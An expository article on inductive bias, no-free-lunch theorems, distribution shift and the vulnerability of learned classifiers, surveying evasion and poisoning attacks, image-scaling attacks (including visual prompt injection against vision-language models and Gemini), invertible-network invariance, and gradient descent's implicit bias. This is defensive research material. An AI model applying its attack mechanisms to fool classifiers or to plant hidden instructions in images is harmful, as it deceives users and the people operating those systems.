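# Inductive bias and training-data mismatch as sources of vulnerability in learned classifiers

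## Why every classifier needs assumptions

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as "spam" or "not spam", a program file as "safe" or "malicious", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, an algorithm produces this function from examples that engineers have collected with their correct labels. Whether the function labels new cases correctly depends on assumptions about which patterns in the examples carry over to them. Some of these assumptions are deliberate, but many are side effects of how engineers encoded the inputs, how they set up the training program, or which examples were easy to collect. Where an assumption is false, the classifier makes mistakes, and a person who knows where it is false can cause those mistakes deliberately.

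A learning algorithm starts with a training set of labelled examples and a set of candidate functions, also called the hypothesis space, which contains every function the algorithm could return. The candidates might be all straight-line boundaries between two classes, or all the functions that one neural network computes as its numerical parameters vary. Training searches the candidates for one with low loss on the training set, where loss is a number that scores how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss, 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training usually minimizes a smoother substitute, because 0/1 loss doesn't show which small change to a parameter would help. Engineers then measure the result on a held-out test set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

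### Why the data alone cannot label a new case

In the 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no preferences beyond agreement with its examples cannot label anything new. Suppose the learner considers every possible function and keeps only those that agree with the training set. For any input outside that set, each remaining function that labels it positive has a counterpart that labels it negative and is otherwise identical. The counterpart also agrees with the training set, so the remaining functions split evenly between the two labels. More examples rule out more functions, but those that remain still split evenly on any unseen input.

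Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). This is now usually called inductive bias. It need not involve prejudice, and a learner without it would be useless.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the argument with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not). That gives 2³ = 8 possible bowls and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Suppose the training set contains every bowl except the two that are both hot and bright, and none of the six it contains is tasty. There are four ways to label the remaining two bowls, and all four fit the training set equally well. The last two columns below give the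 error, on those two bowls, of two classifiers that both fit the training set perfectly.

| Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking | Error of "never tasty" | Error of "tasty only if hot, bright and reeking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 1/2 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1/2 | 0 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1/2 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 | 1/2 |

Each unseen bowl is tasty in exactly two of the four rows. Each classifier labels both bowls correctly in one row, one bowl correctly in two rows, and neither correctly in one row, so its average error is 1/2. Any other way of labeling the two bowls gives the same counts. Six bad bowls out of six are some evidence about the other two if similar bowls tend to taste alike, but that is an assumption about oatmeal that the table doesn't contain.

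Training data leaves more undetermined as the number of features grows. With m yes/no features there are 2^m possible inputs, and n distinct training examples leave 2^(2^m − n) labellings that fit. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 such features, which gives about 10^236 possible inputs. Any training set that could be collected would contain only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly all of an image classifier's behaviour comes from its inductive bias, constrained by the examples.

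### Where the assumptions enter

Gordon and desJardins divide bias into two kinds. Representational bias comes from the language in which the learner can express its answers, which includes the features that describe an input, their possible values, and the form a rule may take. Procedural bias comes from how the learner orders its search through the functions that language allows, for example by preferring simple rules to complicated ones. In a neural network, the input encoding and architecture are sources of representational bias, and the optimizer and its settings are sources of procedural bias.

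Their example is a learner that must work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. It receives two examples, a small blue cube that is stable and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but a small blue sphere would be stable under only the first rule. If the engineers left shape out of the encoding, the learner cannot form the right rule however many blocks it receives. If they recorded shape but the search tries colour first, the learner could form the right rule, but the search stops before reaching it. The mistake looks the same from outside in both cases, but the first requires a new encoding and the second a different search.

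Gordon and desJardins also distinguish the strength of a representational bias from its correctness. A strong bias leaves few candidate rules, and a correct one leaves a set that includes the true rule. With fewer candidates, the learner needs fewer examples to tell them apart, but a strong bias that is incorrect excludes the true rule before the learner sees any examples. A weak bias avoids this risk and leaves more of the decision to the search procedure. The representational bias and the search procedure's own bias can also reinforce or oppose each other, an interaction that Gordon and desJardins noted few researchers had studied.

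A third source of assumptions, outside their scheme, is the choice of training examples. One blue sphere in the training set would have shown whether color or shape determined the label, whichever rule the learner tried first. Selecting examples determines which rules fit them, so it is not quite inductive bias by Mitchell's definition, which concerns the choice among rules that fit. But whoever collected only blue cubes and red spheres shaped the outcome as surely as whoever wrote the search procedure, and probably without noticing.

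### The no-free-lunch theorem and a reply to it

The oatmeal table is a small case of a general result, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Take two classes, 0/1 loss and a finite number of possible inputs, more of them than there are training examples. Average over every possible relation between inputs and labels, giving each the same weight. Then every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set, namely 1/2. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's notation,

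E[ L_{D∖S}(A(S)) ] = 1/2,

where A is the algorithm, S the training set, D the true relation between inputs and labels, and L_{D∖S} the error on inputs that S does not contain. The expectation runs over D, uniformly, and over the training sets that D might produce.

"Every algorithm" includes perverse ones, such as anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, a common practice, compares algorithms on examples held back from training and chooses the best, while anti-cross-validation chooses the worst. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that the two do equally well on the uniform average. He concluded that a low error on a large training set, even with a modest set of candidates, does not by itself make a low error on unseen inputs probable. The exact tie depends on the loss. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that, for squared error, some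 algorithms have an advantage before any assumption about the problem.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent. They argue that the uniform average is itself an assumption, one that makes the labels of seen inputs uninformative about the unseen ones and so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no algorithm working from data alone is good for every problem. On their account, many standard methods use both data and a set of candidates that somebody chose, and one can justify such a method relative to that choice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the uniform distribution is only a tool for proving things. But he adds that showing the real world is not uniform does not by itself justify choosing one algorithm over another. Performance depends on how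 well the algorithm matches the problems it is used on, so one has to know in which direction the world departs from uniformity.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose that real problems have simple answers. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data. Almost all strings are incompressible. At most one in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself, so nearly all the labellings in a uniform average are noise. A trained network that predicts real labels well, however, can be used to compress them, since one needs to store only the network and corrections to its errors. Goldblum and colleagues did this for a range of tabular datasets and for two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On most of the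 tabular datasets and both photograph collections, the network and corrections together took much less space than a list of the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

They also argue that neural networks are biased toward simplicity. They took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, arranged the columns as pixels, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks did well even though the data lacked the spatial structure such networks exploit, and a mathematical bound based on simplicity alone came close to the networks' measured error. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2-type networks, with random parameters, produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

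Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in decisions about model design. The evidence supports them on the practical question, and the later spread of one architecture across text, images and tables is consistent with their conclusion. Mitchell's argument still holds, because a preference for simple answers is an inductive bias that happens to suit many problems.

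Simplicity also depends on the encoding. In the *Limitations* section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe the same eight cases with two sets of yes/no features. The first set is *x*, *y* and *z*. The second is *a*, *b* and *c*, where *a* is true when an odd number of *x*, *y* and *z* are true, *b* when exactly one of *x* and *y* is, and *c* when exactly one of *y* and *z* is. The rule "an odd number of *x*, *y* and *z* are true" needs a large decision tree in the first encoding but is just *a* in the second. The rule *y* becomes "an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are true" in the second encoding, so neither encoding is inherently simpler.

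Goldblum and colleagues state a further limit of the reply. Whether a learner generalizes poorly on some problems is a separate question from whether it fails on inputs that are unlike its training data or that an attacker has altered. A network may suit a problem well on average and still rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter.

### What a test score measures

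Most learning theory rests on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training cases and future cases all come independently from the same probability distribution D over inputs and labels. The risk of a classifier f is the probability that f mislabels a new case from D. Nobody knows D, so nobody can calculate the risk, but a held-out test set gives an estimate. Under the i.i.d. assumption, f mislabels each test case independently with probability equal to the risk, so over many cases the share of errors settles near the risk. The training set can't provide this estimate, because the algorithm chose f for its fit to those examples.

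The estimate is remarkably good. If engineers compare N classifiers on the same n test cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of them has a risk above its measured error by more than

√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

For one classifier, 20,000 test cases and δ = 0.01, that is about 1.1 percentage points. The formula depends on N only through its logarithm, so the gap stays small even when choosing the best of 100 million classifiers. Goldblum and colleagues put it at under 3.4 points, and the formula gives about 2.4.

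Wolpert (2020) is not fully persuaded by guarantees of this type. They hold the unknown truth fixed and average over data sets, although the data set is known. They lead to guarantees about unseen inputs only with some assumption about which problems are likely. He remarks that scientists argue over almost every other bias in learning but never over the one that held-out tests rely on, which nobody has stated formally.

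A more pressing problem for a classifier's security is that the whole calculation refers to D. If the cases in actual use come from another distribution (a distribution shift), the test score still holds for D, but the bound does not cover the new cases. Even a small shift can lower accuracy. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The leading models scored lower on these than on the original tests, though their ranking stayed nearly the same. Goldblum and colleagues cite this result as a sign of minor differences between the old and new images, since overfitting to the old test set could explain very little of the drop.

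A test score also cannot reveal which rule a classifier has learned. If every cube in the collection is blue and every sphere is red, the colour rule and the shape rule both score 100% on a randomly chosen test set. Splitting the collection at random makes the test fair by the i.i.d. standard, but it also means that the test set contains no red cubes or blue spheres, which are the examples that would distinguish the two rules.

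Finally, the score is an average over inputs drawn from D. A classifier may be wrong throughout some region of inputs that D almost never produces, and 20,000 draws will probably all miss that region. Someone who can choose the input can pick one from it directly.

### Attacks, and where NIST draws the line

In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by adding or altering training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished classifier. Both violate the i.i.d. assumption, poisoning by corrupting the training distribution and evasion by replacing the distribution of inputs the classifier receives later.

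Evasion usually relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Measuring evasion requires a limit on how large the change can be. For images, a common rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount, so that a person would still see the same picture. The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and how it was trained, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

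Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after attacks have searched for allowed changes that would make it fail. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and the attacks find allowed changes that make it mislabel 40 of those 95, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it, since a better attack might make the classifier mislabel another 20. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe this as a contrast between average-case and worst-case performance, and report that systems optimized for accuracy alone tend to do badly in the worst case.

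Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current edition of a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's scope has changed slightly between versions. In the 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) defined attacks by malevolent intent. They wrote that design flaws and data biases could also harm a system, but were out of scope because they were unintentional. NIST withdrew that draft in March 2023 in favour of a successor. In the January 2024 edition, NIST conceded that an adversary might exploit such flaws and biases, but still left them out. In the current edition, design and implementation flaws remain out of scope when they cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. The sentence on scope no longer mentions data biases, and the concession about exploitation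 has been removed.

Stopping here is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it leaves out much of why the attacks work. The 2025 text itself goes beyond this boundary when Vassilev and colleagues mention, as one possible explanation of adversarial examples, that image models rely on features that do not match human perception. A model can learn such features in ordinary training, without any attacker.

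## How input encoding and architecture limit what a classifier can notice

A classifier labels an object using only a list of numbers that other programs have computed from it, and each of those programs discards some information. When a camera photographs a road sign, it records light at a grid of points, so detail finer than the grid is lost. The file stores perhaps 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each. Many image networks then accept only one input size. VGG19 and ResNet, two widely used designs from the mid-2010s, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a resizing routine first shrinks the photograph from 36 million numbers to 150,528, or about one for every 239 in the file.

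A classifier can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the encoding and g is the trained part. If φ(x) = φ(x′), then f(x) = f(x′) for any g. If the two inputs deserve different labels, the classifier must mislabel at least one of them, and a larger network or more training data won't help. The toy-block learner whose encoding left out shape had the same problem.

An attacker gains from any difference that the encoding hides. This is easiest to see with program files. A malware classifier typically works from features such as the file's size and the text strings it contains. If the encoding records that a string is present but not whether the program ever uses it, dead text counts as much as working code. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that an antivirus product from Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary, gave far too much weight to strings from a popular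 video game. Malicious files containing those strings often passed as safe, although they behaved exactly as before. Cylance changed the model and, among other repairs, removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. A held-out test would probably have missed the fault, since ordinary malware has no reason to contain text from a game. (Malware also changes over time without any such trick, which is a matter for a later section.)

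In the same year, McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) argued in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* that the field's focus on learning methods, with little regard to representation, might be adding risk. They did not conclude that an encoding should keep everything. Raw input contains much variation irrelevant to the task, and a network that receives it is likely to learn some of it. They noted that human hearing and sight take in only a limited band of frequencies. Discarding information is therefore sometimes a defence, if designers discard the right information.

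### Which pixels survive resizing

Image resizing shows the problem well because its arithmetic is simple enough to analyse completely. To shrink a row of n pixels to n′, a routine moves along the row in steps of β = n/n′ and, at each stop, takes a weighted average of the pixels inside a window of width σ. When the step is longer than the window, the pixels between windows contribute nothing. Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) that, in two dimensions, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². The table applies this bound to four common routines. A step of 4 corresponds to shrinking an image from 896 to 224 pixels a side.

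| Routine | Window width | Share of pixels used, step of 4 | Share of pixels used, step of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear | 2 | at most 1/4 | at most 1/16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | up to all | at most 1/4 |
| Area | same as the step | all | all |

In an image-scaling attack, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker alters the pixels that resizing samples, so that a different picture appears in the smaller image. A person looking at the full image sees only faint noise, because the altered pixels are scattered thinly among many others, but the classifier receives little besides those pixels. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier. Even a network with perfect robust accuracy would fail, because it would receive an ordinary picture of something else.

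Quiring and colleagues examined the three imaging libraries that most machine-learning software used at the time. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window narrow no matter how much the image shrank. Pillow widened it in proportion to the step for every routine except nearest neighbour. The team then showed manipulated images to 36 people. Participants missed most of the manipulations with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the step exceeded 5, but they spotted the hidden picture every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic routines.

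Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight, did even better. Attacks designed against it still changed the label, but only by overwriting so much of the original, about half the pixels in most images, that the second picture became visible. A second defence replaces each sampled pixel with the median of its neighbours before resizing. It restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked images and left the prediction unchanged for about 99% of the others. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that protecting images with antialiasing, which smooths an image before sampling it, reduces performance by only a couple of percent.

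These defences stop the attacker from choosing the small image freely, but they don't fix the model's weaknesses. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) reported that most of them fail when an attack exploits the resizing step and the network's weaknesses together. The detection methods in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) caught 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture, but fewer of those that changed only a small area. Searching for periodic patterns caught 90% of these smaller changes, but an attacker who knew about the search could defeat it. Comparing the manipulated pixels with their clean neighbours caught fewer, at least 75%, but was harder for an informed attacker to defeat.

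Newer systems still have this problem. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported mismatches between what users saw and what the model received in several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. The company advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the image the model will receive. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that current models could read text in some shrunken images that they could not read at the larger size. Shrinking can also cause errors without an attacker. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) identifies lost detail as a major cause of errors in vision-language models, which take images and text together. This includes models designed for high resolution,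 because they also shrink any image that exceeds their limit.

Better resampling reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it, because any routine that turns many numbers into fewer must give some different images the same result. Averaging neighbouring pixels of 100 and 100 gives 100, and so does averaging 80 and 120. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this to make pairs of images that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. In one pair, one image contains three marks and the other contains two. Area scaling does not prevent this. The method reverses the usual attack, which changes the small image while leaving the large one looking the same.

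On such a pair, any model that receives only the resized image scores exactly 50%, however much it reasons. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried 45 pairs on the preprocessing of three vision-language models. All 45 collided, while none of 147 control attempts did. Their method could produce pairs for 17 of 20 resizing configurations, and all 17 shrank the image by a whole-number factor. The practical danger is smaller than these figures suggest. Natural images are rarely a suitable size, and only 8 of 200 benchmark images resized to fit gave a pair with clearly legible marks. A system that processes images at their original resolution avoids this particular collision.

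### Too sensitive and too invariant

Even when the encoding preserves the evidence, a trained network may ignore it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues distinguished two opposite faults in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Let o(x) be the label a careful person would give to input x. A classifier is oversensitive if changing x to x* changes its label even though o(x*) = o(x). It is excessively invariant if its label stays the same even though o(x*) ≠ o(x). Most research on adversarial examples concerns the first fault. The colliding pairs above are cases of the second, and they are built in before training begins.

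If there is no limit on the size of the change, one image can illustrate both faults. Suppose an image shows a dog and the classifier labels it "cat". If the image was made by altering a correctly labelled photograph of a dog, the classifier reacted to a change that didn't matter, but if it was made by altering a photograph of a cat, the classifier failed to react to a change that mattered.

Excessive invariance is hard to study in ordinary networks because their layers discard information that can't be recovered by running the computation backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network in which every step has an exact inverse. It turns an image of d numbers into another list of d numbers. The classifier determines the label from the first C of these, one per class, and ignores the other d − C. The researchers combined the class numbers from one image with the ignored numbers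 from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. This image looked to a person like the second one, but by construction the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The invertible network was about as accurate as standard ones, mislabelling 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. Invertibility did not cause the fault, because a search on ResNet-152, which is not invertible, found images with the same fault, although their class scores matched only approximately. In a simpler test, the points to classify lay on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet a point could move along some directions from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

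Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct label. Once a few cues predict the training labels, using the rest does little to reduce this loss. A second classifier trained only on the ignored numbers outperformed the original, which showed that those numbers still contained the unused evidence. To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues trained the second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers and the main network to prevent it from doing so, which pushed the evidence into the class numbers.

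To test the repair, the researchers added an artificial cue to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel indicated the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. All the networks had error rates below 1% while the cue was present. The table gives their error rates after the researchers removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

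| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, modified loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 38 points is relative to the ResNet. With the architecture held fixed, the new loss gained about 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. That is a real effect, but the network trained with the new loss still misclassified most of the digits with shuffled textures.

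Making a classifier more robust may also make it ignore features that matter. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that deep networks are strongly biased towards ignoring features that do not separate the training classes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, uses this bias to make the network more robust. The network becomes less sensitive because it ignores more features, which helps only if those features are irrelevant.

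Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in robustness because they use different representations. *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a constructed problem. Each point lies on a line close to a whole number, and its correct label depends on whether certain binary digits of that number contain an odd number of ones. Some of the training labels are wrong. A classifier that works with the digits cannot fit the wrong labels, so it predicts the majority label near each number. With enough data, it makes no errors on new points, even if an attacker moves them by any distance below 1/4.

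A classifier that divides the number line into intervals can fit every wrong label in its training data by cutting a tiny interval around it. It can still classify new points without error, because they almost never land in those intervals. But an attacker can move a point into one, and for any permitted distance, however small, enough training data brings the error under attack to at least 10%. The proof doesn't show that image networks fail for this reason. But in a separate experiment on photographs, Sanyal and colleagues found that training a network on finer classes and then merging them made it more robust than training it on the broad classes directly, presumably because it had to learn a richer representation.

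### Architecture as an assumption about the input

A network's architecture adds its own assumptions. In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for each input, so mapping a 32 by 32 greyscale image to an output of the same size takes 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, and a 3 by 3 filter needs only 9 weights. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

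A fully connected network makes neither assumption. It learns just as well if someone scrambles the pixels of every image in the same way, although a person could no longer recognize anything. For photographs, convolution is a strong and mostly correct bias, so a convolutional network needs fewer examples than a fully connected one.

Convolutional networks also have biases that nobody chose on purpose. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, found one with a very simple task. If each of the 1,024 pixels in a small greyscale image is one axis of a space, a direction in that space is a pattern that one can add to the image or subtract from it. The researchers generated images as

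x = εyv + w,

where y is the label, +1 or −1, v is the pattern, ε is its strength, and w is random noise that contains none of v. Measuring how much of v an image contains, and checking the sign, gives the right label every time. For the patterns, they used stripes of different widths and angles.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, learned the rule for every pattern from 10,000 examples. Modern convolutional networks, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, fitted the training images almost perfectly but labelled new ones well for only some patterns, because they had fitted the noise for the others. The two networks with the strongest biases toward particular patterns also did best on ordinary photographs.

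Much of the cause lay in pooling layers, which replace small blocks of values with a summary such as their average. Pooling is in effect a resizing routine inside the network, and it confuses fine patterns with coarse ones in the same way. Consider a row of D values from which pooling keeps every S-th, leaving M = D/S. Stripes of frequency ℓ then become indistinguishable from stripes of frequency ℓ + M, ℓ + 2M and so on, and noise at those frequencies lands on top of the signal. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach afterwards rises with γ(ℓ), where

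γ(ℓ)² = S·|m(ℓ)|² / ( |m(ℓ+M)|² + … + |m(ℓ+(S−1)M)|² ),

and m(ℓ) is the strength with which the averaging lets frequency ℓ through. Pooling can also slow training along some directions when no information is lost. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, performance evened out across the patterns and test accuracy improved, even though the change gave the networks more capacity to memorize.

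Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked an architecture's preferred directions before training by measuring how strongly the outputs of randomly initialized networks responded to changes along each one. They then rotated the CIFAR-10 data to reverse this ranking, moving whatever lay along the most preferred direction to the least preferred, and so on. The rotation destroys no information, and the networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped sharply. In another experiment, the researchers added an artificial cue to the training images. When the cue lay along a preferred direction, ResNet-18 relied on it and failed on normal test images, but the network largely ignored a cue along one of the least preferred directions. Knowing the architecture therefore helps predict which planted cues will work. Networks may also pack several features into shared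 directions, a possibility discussed in a later section.

The effect also appears in problems that need a curved boundary. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes on concentric circles in a randomly tilted plane within a high-dimensional space. A fully connected network with one hidden layer learned the circular boundary at any tilt if it was wide enough, but the much larger ResNet-18 rarely did. They propose that training can bend a network's decision boundary only along certain directions fixed by the architecture, and that if the useful signal lies outside those directions, the network fits noise within them instead.

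Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggested transformers as a natural next subject for their method. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can combine information from any two patches in its first layer, so it assumes less about locality than a convolutional network does. Its performance still depends on how the image is presented. *Can't Find Waldo* reports that adding blank space around an unchanged picture worsened the performance of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, because the model's attention spread into the empty regions.

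## How gradient descent settles on fragile solutions

A network's architecture determines which functions it can compute, and training selects one of them. Even when these functions include a robust classifier, training may produce a fragile one that scores just as well on held-out data. This is a case of procedural bias, and theorists have worked out exactly how it arises in a few simple settings.

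Nearly all neural networks learn by some version of gradient descent. Let θ stand for all of a network's parameters and L(θ) for its loss on the training set. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training starts from random values, usually small ones, and repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the learning rate, whose effect on robustness is a matter for the next section. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, an idealized version with infinitely small steps.

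### Implicit bias

A modern network usually has more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the data. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. If training starts from (0, 0), every gradient step points along the input, so the weights move straight to (1, 2) and stop there. Of all the exact fits, this one has the smallest length, √(w₁² + w₂²), although the loss has no term that favors short weight vectors.

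This tendency, called the implicit bias of gradient descent, is exact in linear models like this one and approximate in some networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a network with one hidden layer, trained to predict numbers from high-dimensional inputs, ends up very close to the shortest fit but not exactly on it.

Classification is different because the usual losses never reach zero. If y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the network's output, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). It keeps falling as correct outputs grow, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction settles. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, rely on a theorem about that direction, which Lyu and Li and then Ji and Telgarsky had proved a few years earlier. Suppose that scaling all the parameters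 up or down only scales the output, and that the average loss on n training examples has fallen below 1/n. Gradient flow then converges in direction to a stationary point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The solution is the parameter vector with the smallest norm that puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary, with an output of at least 1 in absolute value. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not be the best solution.

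This bias is usually useful, and it helps explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples still classify new cases well. But it constrains the size of the output relative to the size of the parameters, whereas resistance to attack depends on how far an input must move before its label changes. These two measures are equivalent in a linear classifier but can differ greatly in a network with a hidden layer.

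Attackers can also use the theorem to learn about the training data, because at a stationary point the network's weights are combinations of its training examples. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack that infers which candidate examples were in the training set by checking which ones best satisfy the stationary-point conditions. Earlier researchers had used the same conditions to reconstruct dozens of training examples almost pixel for pixel, though only from simple models and small datasets.

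### One hundred clusters

Frei and colleagues studied robustness using data that fall into clusters. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) uses a version with simpler arithmetic. There are K cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_K, each a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Suppose half of them are positive and half negative. Each input is a randomly chosen centre plus random noise, and its training label records only whether that centre is positive or negative, not which centre it is. Sorting handwritten digits into odd and even is roughly like this, with each digit as a cluster.

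The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each term is a neuron. It measures how well the input matches a pattern wⱼ, adds a constant bⱼ, and outputs zero if the result is negative. (ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function max(0, z).)

One way to solve the task is to use a single neuron for each class. Its pattern is the sum of that class's centres, which points in the same direction as their average:

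F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μₖ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μₖ·x),

where Σ₊ runs over the positive centres and Σ₋ over the negative ones. The alternative is to give every centre its own neuron:

G(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μₖ·x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μₖ·x)^p.

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU network, and a larger p makes weak matches count for less.

Let K = 100 and take an input at a positive centre. It matches that centre with strength 1 and every other centre with strength 0, so F(x) = 1. The worst direction for the averaging classifier leads away from all 50 positive centres and towards all 50 negative ones. A step of length t in that direction lowers each positive match by t/10 and raises each negative match by t/10. The sum of the positive matches falls to 1 − 5t and the sum of the negative matches rises to 5t, so the output is 1 − 10t. The output reaches zero at t = 0.1, and any longer step flips the label. For K clusters,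 the output reaches zero at t = 1/√K, so the classifier becomes more fragile as the number of clusters grows.

The same step of 0.1 barely affects the centre-by-centre classifier with p = 2. Its output falls from 1 to 0.99² − 50 × 0.01², or about 0.975. The shortest step that can flip its label is √2/2 (about 0.71), half the distance between two centres. No classifier can withstand longer steps at every centre, because the label has to change somewhere on the line between a positive centre and a negative one.

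| Classifier, K = 100 | Output on a positive centre | Output after the step of 0.1 | Shortest step that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Centre by centre, p = 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Centre by centre, p = 2 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.71 |

The middle row shows that a separate neuron for each centre is not enough. With p = 1, fifty tiny matches to negative centres add up, and a step of length 1/√51 flips the label. Squaring the matches makes them negligible. A threshold also works, because if each neuron stays at zero until its match exceeds 0.5, no step shorter than 0.5 can change the label. The robust network that Frei and colleagues constructed uses such thresholds.

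All three classifiers are almost perfect on clean data, so a held-out test would not distinguish them. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and the noise has a typical length of 1, ten times the length of the attack. Random noise spreads over all the dimensions, so very little of it lies along the one direction that affects the averaging classifier's output. The noise typically shifts that output by about 0.1, and a mistake would take a shift of 1, which is ten standard deviations.

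### Why training arrives at the average

The minimization problem above suggests why gradient descent favours the averaging classifier. With 50 positive and 50 negative centres, this classifier needs ½‖θ‖² = 2√50, or about 14, to output 1 on every positive centre and −1 on every negative one. The centre-by-centre network with p = 1 needs 100, or 1 for each neuron. Averaging meets the same constraints with a much smaller parameter norm because it uses only two neurons to cover all 100 centres.

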